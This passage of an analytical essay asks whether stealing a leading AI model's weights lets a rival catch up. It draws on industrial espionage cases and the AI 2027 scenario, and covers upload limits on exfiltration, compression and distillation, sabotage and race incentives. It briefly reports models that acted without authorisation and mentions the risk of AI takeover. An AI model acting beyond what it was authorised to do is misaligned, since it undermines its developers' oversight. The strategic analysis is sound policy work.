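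An expert report compared Samsung's chips with TSMC's. According to CommonWealth Magazine, some electrodes in Samsung's 28-nanometre chips had a diamond-shaped structure that resembled TSMC's and was quite unlike IBM's. By the next generation, which TSMC called 16 nanometres and Samsung called 14, structural analysis alone might not reveal which company had made a chip. Engineers facing the same physics can arrive at similar designs independently, but the experts found similarities in many small details. The magazine reported shock in the industry that an advantage TSMC had built over more than 20 years, with hundreds of billions of Taiwan dollars, seemed to have vanished.

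This was in effect a claim that the gap had closed, and it soon proved wrong. Samsung and TSMC both made the A9 chip for Apple's 2015 iPhones, but TSMC alone made the A10 a year later and has made Apple's iPhone processors since. Samsung thus caught up with TSMC about six years after Liang left TSMC, and as a supplier to Apple it matched TSMC for one chip generation.

Orders are an imperfect measure of a technical lead. Samsung reportedly offered Apple discounts to win most of the A9 business, so price may partly explain its share. Apple also had a commercial reason to prefer TSMC, because Samsung's phones compete with the iPhone. Even so, of all the cases, this one most resembles a theft by a well-equipped AI developer. Samsung could use what it had learned in large-scale manufacturing, but it still did not keep up with TSMC's next generations. The know-how at issue covered existing processes,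 and TSMC kept the organisation that was developing new ones.

### When the thief is the customer

AMSC, an American company formerly named American Superconductor, made software that regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. Its biggest customer was the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, which had contracted to buy more than $800 million of its products and services. Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, who secretly downloaded the software's source code in March 2011. Sinovel installed software compiled from that code in several turbines in Massachusetts. It also cancelled about $800 million of orders, according to the law firm Orrick.

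An American jury convicted Sinovel of stealing trade secrets in January 2018 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*). The theft is established, but the size of the loss is less clear. Prosecutors alleged a loss of more than $800 million when they announced the charges (U.S. Department of Justice, *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*), and the court later found a loss of more than $550 million. Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of that, on top of a $1.5 million fine (U.S. Department of Justice, *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*). After the theft, AMSC lost more than $1 billion in stock-market value and cut almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. Sinovel might have bought less from AMSC for other reasons too, so the theft may not explain all of these losses.

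Once AMSC's code was copied, Sinovel had software good enough for its own turbines and did not need to surpass AMSC at writing it. AMSC's programmers still knew how to write the next version, but AMSC had lost the customer who would have paid for much of it. A robbed firm can keep its technical lead and still lose the income that sustains it. The worked example leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the theft does not affect the growth of the leader's compute.

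### Twenty years of East German spying

East Germany stole from West German industry continuously and sold little in the same markets. The historical record is unusually good because East Germany's foreign intelligence service logged informants' reports in a database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Glitz and Meyersson used this database in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017) to measure what the spying achieved.

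The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants, with the date, source and a few keywords for each. Glitz and Meyersson used the most common keywords to assign 151,627 of these items to 16 industrial sectors. About two thirds of the assigned items concerned computers and electronics. For each sector, they compared the inflow of information with the change over the next three years in the gap between West and East German total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They controlled for each side's patent applications and the initial size of the gap.

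Sectors that received more stolen information caught up faster. This comparison could be misleading, because there is more to steal in a sector where the victim is innovating quickly. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, many of them probably because they had retired or lost their jobs. The effect estimated this way was more than twice their basic estimate, but too imprecise to prove that the basic estimate was too low.

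The table gives their estimates of West German industrial productivity as a multiple of East Germany's. In the last column, they assume that East Germany would have done more research of its own without spies.

| | 1972 | 1989 | 1989 without spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 sectors | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Computers and electronics | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated a larger effect in the published article than in the earlier version. Without spying, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower, which would make the last figure in the first row about 3.3. On a logarithmic scale, spying closed about 5% of the productivity gap by the earlier estimate and 12% by the later one.

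That was a small gain from two decades of successful theft. The gap still grew in electronics, where the spies focused their efforts. In November 1986, the head of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the intelligence service for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants supplied the technology in 1988. The historian Kristie Macrakis, cited by OODA Loop, describes early successes such as copying IBM's 360 mainframe, but says espionage stalled when East Germany turned to advanced memory chips.

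The spying also displaced research. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without spies, East Germany would have made up roughly a quarter of the resulting productivity loss with its own inventions. Meyersson told an interviewer that spying is a way to keep up, but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

Two of their other findings suggest that stealing AI technology would be especially useful. Only 2.8% of the items that the intelligence service graded were rated "very valuable", but these produced most of the benefit. The weights of a leading AI model would surely earn that grade. Spying also helped most in the sectors where East Germany was already closest to the West, presumably because its engineers there could use what they received. The estimated effect was about twelve times as large in the quarter of cases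 nearest the West German level as in the quarter furthest from it. Chinese AI developers are only months behind the leader, so they could probably use nearly everything they stole.

East Germany also had a planned economy and faced a trade embargo, both of which may have limited what it could do with good information. West German productivity grew no more slowly in the sectors that the spies targeted most than in other sectors. The two economies hardly competed for customers, so West Germany lost part of its lead but kept the means to extend it.

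### Robbed firms on average

Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 attempts to steal commercial secrets from US companies, of which 126 succeeded. China was the beneficiary in about four fifths of all cases. In more than half of the cases, the victim was one of the three largest listed companies in its industry.

Kao and Tadepalli compared the victims with other firms in the same narrow industry. Within five years of a successful theft, a victim's revenue was about 40% lower than expected from the comparison, and it had not recovered when the study period ended, eight to ten years after the theft. Research spending fell by a similar amount, but more gradually, and this estimate is less certain. Companies that thieves had targeted unsuccessfully showed no such decline, which makes it more likely that the thefts caused the declines.

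Taken alone, these results weaken the claim that a leader can rebuild, because the average victim had not regained its position a decade later. But revenue losses were greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli think the most likely reason is that secrets in fast-moving industries soon go out of date, though firms in slow-moving ones may also be less able to invent a replacement. In the worked example, too, the leader recovers slowly when its training total grows slowly.

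Silk is an extreme case of a slow-moving technology. Glitz and Meyersson write that in the sixth century two monks smuggled silkworm eggs from China to the Byzantine Empire, which built a profitable silk industry and broke the Chinese monopoly. Silkworms reproduce, so one theft was enough, and China had no improved silkworm to regain its lead.

The fall in research spending matters more for AI than the fall in revenue. If theft left a leader with 40% less compute, it would have 3 times the thief's compute instead of 5 times. At tenfold yearly growth, its long-run lead would then be 5.7 months instead of 8.4. But Kao and Tadepalli found cuts in research only in industries with many competitors. In concentrated industries, the victims apparently still earned enough to pay for research. AI is a concentrated industry for now, because only a few companies can train leading models.

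American exports in the targeted industries fell by about 40% over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that China had taken a larger share of world markets. They are less sure of this result, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spying had failed. Their sample also includes only thefts that became public, and undetected ones may have turned out differently.

### What carries over to AI models

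An AI leader whose weights are stolen loses more on the first day than most victims of industrial theft did, because weights can be copied exactly. Samsung took years to catch up with TSMC, and East German engineers had to reconstruct IBM's computers from samples and documents. A thief with the weights can run an identical model once it has adapted its hardware and software, much as Sinovel had working turbine software and the Byzantines had living silkworms.

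Even an exact copy of a technology does not give the thief the next generation. TSMC's next generation ended Samsung's brief parity, and NovelAI's stolen model was out of date in little more than a year. Leading AI developers now replace their models faster than that, which can help a robbed leader but also gives it less time to regain its lead within one cycle, as the rebuilding claim requires. TSMC came closest to doing so, but the leak it was recovering from had taken years to have its full effect.

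Chips serve the same role in AI that factories did in these industries. Samsung had enough manufacturing capacity to catch up with TSMC, while the hobbyists who took NovelAI's model had too little compute to compete with the company's later models. A thief with a fifth or a tenth of the leader's compute falls between these two cases.

Access to customers decided the outcome for AMSC. How much it matters in AI depends on what the thief does with the model. A state that runs the model in secret takes no sales from the leader, so the leader keeps earning money for its next chips. West German industry was in a similar position. A thief that sold the model cheaply to the leader's customers could do lasting damage without training a better one, although it would need a great many chips to serve them.

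An AI model that does research can help build its successor, for the thief as well as for the leader. No thief in these cases had that kind of help, because the stolen turbine software and TSMC's process could not do research.

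## How each side changes course after a theft

The leader and the thief would probably change their behavior after a theft, but both claims assume that they otherwise carry on as before. A developer that discovers a theft will tighten its security and may get help from its government, while the thief can exploit its new model and has reason to expect retaliation. Some of these reactions would speed up the leader's recovery, and others could prevent it.

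### What the leader can do

In *AI 2027*, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the leader's security team. Everyone who works on its models then has two months to get a security clearance. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathise with AI safety lose their access or jobs. This does little harm to the leader in the scenario, because AI systems already do much of the research.

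A leader that depended more on its staff would lose more if a theft led to limits on who could work with its models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. If a government applied such a rule to a developer's own researchers after a theft, it would exclude many of the people who give the United States its advantage in talent.

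The table uses the earlier formula for automated research to estimate roughly how many months the leader needs to regain a six-month lead if tighter security slows its research.

| Compute ratio | No slowdown | 20% slower | 40% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 25 | never |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

A leader with five or ten times the thief's chips can absorb the burden of heavy security, which helps it rebuild its lead by keeping the thief from stealing its new methods and next model. If the leader has only twice the chips, the burden of strict security could prevent it from recovering.

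The leader can also limit releases, which hinders distillation but reduces its sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to go public, Mowshowitz (2026) counts roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy compute and $131 billion in hand. A company in that position needs revenue from customers to pay for its chips. Limiting releases for a few months probably favours the rebuilding claim, but doing so for years would favour the closure claim, unless the leader could sell weaker models instead or a government made up the lost revenue.

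Pooling compute would help the leader more. In August of the scenario, American officials plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to seize trailing companies' data centres if the lead is in danger. This would raise the leading project's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, against the thief's 10%, so R would rise from 2 to 5.

At G = 10, a leader with R = 2 is 3.6 months ahead before a theft and regains 2.7 months of that lead in an 8.4-month cycle. If it pools compute on the day of the theft, it ends the same cycle 5.3 months ahead, so pooling lets it rebuild a lead it would otherwise have only partly regained. In practice, the leader would need time to take over the sites and adapt them to its own software, and in the scenario officials only draw up the plan six months after the theft.

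Stricter chip controls work more slowly because they don't remove chips the thief already has. Suppose both sides' chip stocks would triple in a year without new controls, and the controls limit the thief to doubling its stock. R would rise from 5 to 7.5, adding about two months to the long-run lead. This favours the rebuilding claim, but much of the benefit would come after the first training cycle.

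The leader may also retaliate. In *AI 2027*, the President orders cyberattacks on the Chinese project. They do no serious immediate damage, because China has moved 40% of its AI compute to a site with no outside connections. The Pentagon later prepares plans for physical attacks on Chinese data centres. Successful sabotage would help the leader rebuild its lead, provided the thief couldn't sabotage the leader in return.

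In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state that bids aggressively for AI dominance, whether it is ahead or behind, will face sabotage from its rivals, ranging from covert interference with training runs to strikes on data centres. They consider such sabotage relatively easy. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

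If they are right, a robbed leader might never train its next model, because large training runs need a few huge data centres, which are hard to hide. The thief couldn't train a successor either, but it could run the stolen model at many small sites. Mutual sabotage would then preserve the parity that the theft created, and the closure claim could hold even though the leader had more chips. The AI Futures Project assumed that the two sides' sabotage would roughly cancel out, but was quite uncertain about this.

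### What the thief can do

A thief can concentrate its chips in one project. In *AI 2027*, China starts doing this more than half a year before the theft, so the theft isn't the cause. Still, a stolen model would give any government a stronger reason to concentrate its chips. If doing so cut the leading project's compute advantage over the thief's from tenfold to twofold, the leader's long-run lead at G = 10 would fall from 12 months to 3.6. Concentration supports the closure claim more than the theft does because its effect doesn't fade, but the leader would still be ahead.

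The thief can also cut its own research and use the chips to train and run the stolen model. In the earlier example, doubling the share used for training cut the leader's recovery in the first cycle by about a third. But with less research, the thief's methods improve more slowly. If the leader's methods improve 2.5-fold a year and the thief's now improve only 1.6-fold, the leader gains more than two extra months each year. Cutting research therefore favours the closure claim for about a cycle and the rebuilding claim after that.

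A more drastic option is to attack the leader's supply of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips in the scenario, and Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan once their project falls behind. An interruption would support the closure claim, because slower growth in training would also slow the leader's recovery. China would lose the Taiwanese chips it smuggles in or rents abroad, but it makes some chips of its own.

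### If the thief steals again

The thief can also try to steal the leader's next model. The calculations so far are based on the assumption that the thief succeeds only once, which may be false.

The AI Futures Project considered a second theft very plausible and called the choice between one theft and two a toss-up. It settled on one in its scenario for two main reasons. The leader and its government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower to prepare. China also stays only two or three months behind through 2027, so a second theft would gain it too little to justify the extra time and effort.

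In the scenario, a second theft would also be harder for technical reasons. In the first theft, China copies a file of about three terabytes in under two hours. The leader then closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, with little harm to its research. Its next model takes up about ten terabytes, and stealing it in a similar way would take more than three months. Someone would probably notice in that time.

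Greenblatt, who commented on the scenario before it was published, later concluded that China would probably have stolen the full weights of a second model. He had lost some confidence in upload limits because developers were using more reinforcement learning to improve smaller models, and because a thief might be able to compress the file further. At the same upload speed, a file a tenth of the size would take nine days instead of three months.

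The thief might not need the file, because it could distil what the leader's reinforcement learning had added into a model it already has, such as the one it stole first. Greenblatt still thinks a single theft is possible. The leader builds only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so two thefts would give China most of them.

If the thief takes every new model, the lead is the time the thief needs to steal and adapt each one, whatever the compute ratio. A thief that takes one month to steal a model and two to adapt it is never more than three months behind, whether the leader has twice its chips or ten times as many.

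The leader can still run more copies of its model than the thief, but even this advantage shrinks, because a thief that trains nothing can use all its chips to run what it steals. If the leader has five times as many chips as the thief but uses 60% of them to develop its next model, it can run only twice as many copies. The closure claim is nearly true here while the thefts continue. But the thief can't get ahead by stealing, and if the leader secures its next model, the thief has to resume training with whatever staff and methods it has kept.

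### Incentives to invest and to race

A leader that expects every model to be stolen has less reason to invest in new ones. *Hot Take*, a forum post on AI security, describes two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and hardly anyone would invest. If theft were impossible, the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at all kinds of mental work, could dominate everyone else, so developers would have a huge incentive to race. Better security moves the world towards the second extreme.

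The post then raises an objection to its own argument. State spies could almost certainly steal today's models, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build AGI. Mowshowitz now counts $141 billion for Anthropic. Investors probably accept the risk because they expect their returns to come from customers, whom a secret theft by a state wouldn't take away. The threat of theft therefore matters less to a company than to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival.

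People disagree about how theft affects governments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suspects that secure weights make a race worse, because each country fears that its rival has a decisive model, and neither can check. He compares this to two equally armed nuclear powers that each see a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. Each builds more weapons to be safe, sees the other do the same, and builds more again. If each could count the other's weapons, they might stop. Stealing each other's models would let countries check like this. A country that expected its rival to catch up almost at once would also gain less from a sprint.

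Levin proposed letting rivals test each other's models through limited access, without handing over the weights. Habryka replied that a country couldn't easily tell whether it was testing its rival's best model or a deliberately weakened one.

Levin also thinks the nuclear comparison fails. Stealing a model gives a country the model itself, while counting a rival's warheads adds none to its own arsenal. A model that can do research also helps to build its successor, which warheads do little to help with. Extra warheads are worth almost nothing to a country that already has several thousand, but leaving a stolen research model unused may give its rival a huge advantage. Habryka accepted that the help with research is an important argument against letting models spread, but he still expected compute to matter more than weights, which would make the situation more like the nuclear one.

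Two economic models of copying, neither of them about AI, suggest that both men could be right, depending on how often and when thefts happen.

In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001) assume that two firms compete in each industry. Each innovation moves a firm up one step, and a follower has to catch up with the leader before it can take the lead. Both firms choose how much to spend on research. The follower also has a fixed chance at any time of moving up a step by copying, which costs it nothing.

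They find that a little copying almost always speeds up growth, because it brings firms level more often, and level firms have a strong reason to innovate to escape direct competition. Too much copying slows growth, because firms have less reason to do research when the lead it gives them won't last. By analogy, a single theft would make both sides hurry, as Levin fears, while constant theft would discourage them, as Habryka suggests.

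In Acemoglu and Akcigit's *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (2012), a follower that copies the leader catches up immediately, which is closer to the theft of weights. The government decides how easily followers can copy and can set different rules for small and large leads. Acemoglu and Akcigit calculate that the best policy protects large leads more than small ones. This gives a firm that is slightly ahead an extra reason to innovate, because a larger lead would be better protected.

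Greenblatt's forecast, in which thieves get the early research models but not the later ones, follows a similar pattern. The leader then has good reason to hurry through the early stage, when rivals can still steal its models. An economist who wants growth would welcome that, but anyone who wants a slower race would not. The economic models are only a rough guide, because both firms in them are equally able to do research and respond to profits, not to the fear of defeat.

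In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing isn't in any country's interest, including the likely winner's. They think that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, such as an AI takeover or a preventive war, and that winning may not let the winner dominate the losers. They also think cooperation, perhaps with careful deterrence, could bring most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk.

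Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to represent the view they oppose. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. They reply that racing might make sense if the rival were certain to race, but that no rival is certain to, and that each country can influence the other's choice.

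Suppose that a theft in this game brings a lone racer and its rival level, so that each gets 2. If the chance of theft is p, the lone racer can expect 4 − 2p, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint once p is above one half. Each side then does best to hold back if the other does, but still does best to race if the other races. The exact threshold means little, because only the order of the original payoffs matters. But the example shows how expecting theft could help sustain an agreement not to race, though it would not help end a race that has already begun.

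### Leaders that slow down on purpose

Some leaders slow down without an agreement. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei announced the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

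Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It has limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tests the model further, and Amodei says the training delay may run past January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Earlier in the year, after models acted without authorisation, Anthropic paused some training for several weeks and OpenAI paused some for two (Nolan, 2026).

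These slowdowns may matter less than they seem to. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use its chips for post-training. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during the delay. He thinks this figure is slightly too low. But Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

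If a theft happened during such a delay, the thief would get the current model but not the next one, which wouldn't exist yet. The leader would then take longer to pull ahead. In the worked example with R = 5, if the leader's whole programme slips by six weeks while the thief keeps training, the leader is 4.5 months ahead when the successor is ready, instead of 5.3. The lead shrinks by less than six weeks because the thief's total still consists largely of the training it stole, and six more weeks of its own training add relatively little.

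A delay can also save more of the lead than it loses if it prevents a theft. In the same example, the theft of the next model would wipe out a lead of 8.4 months, while a six-week halt would shorten it by at most 1.4 months. Judged only by its effect on the lead, the halt is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the chance of theft by more than about 17 percentage points. If the halt shortens the lead by only two to three days, as Lifland estimates, a reduction of one percentage point is enough.

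A waiting period could also let a thief use a new model for research before the leader does. Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A thief wouldn't have to wait, so it could start first if it stole the model on the day the leader finished it and adapted it in less than 60 days. The leader would still have more chips and its previous model, but it would need to protect the new model's weights most carefully during the wait.

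A long pause is riskier. A leader that is 8.4 months ahead and sure that nobody will steal its model can pause for about that long before the would-be thief catches up. If it pauses after a theft, it falls behind as soon as the thief improves on the stolen copy. Other American companies might overtake it even sooner. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. A theft during the talks would leave very little room to go slowly.
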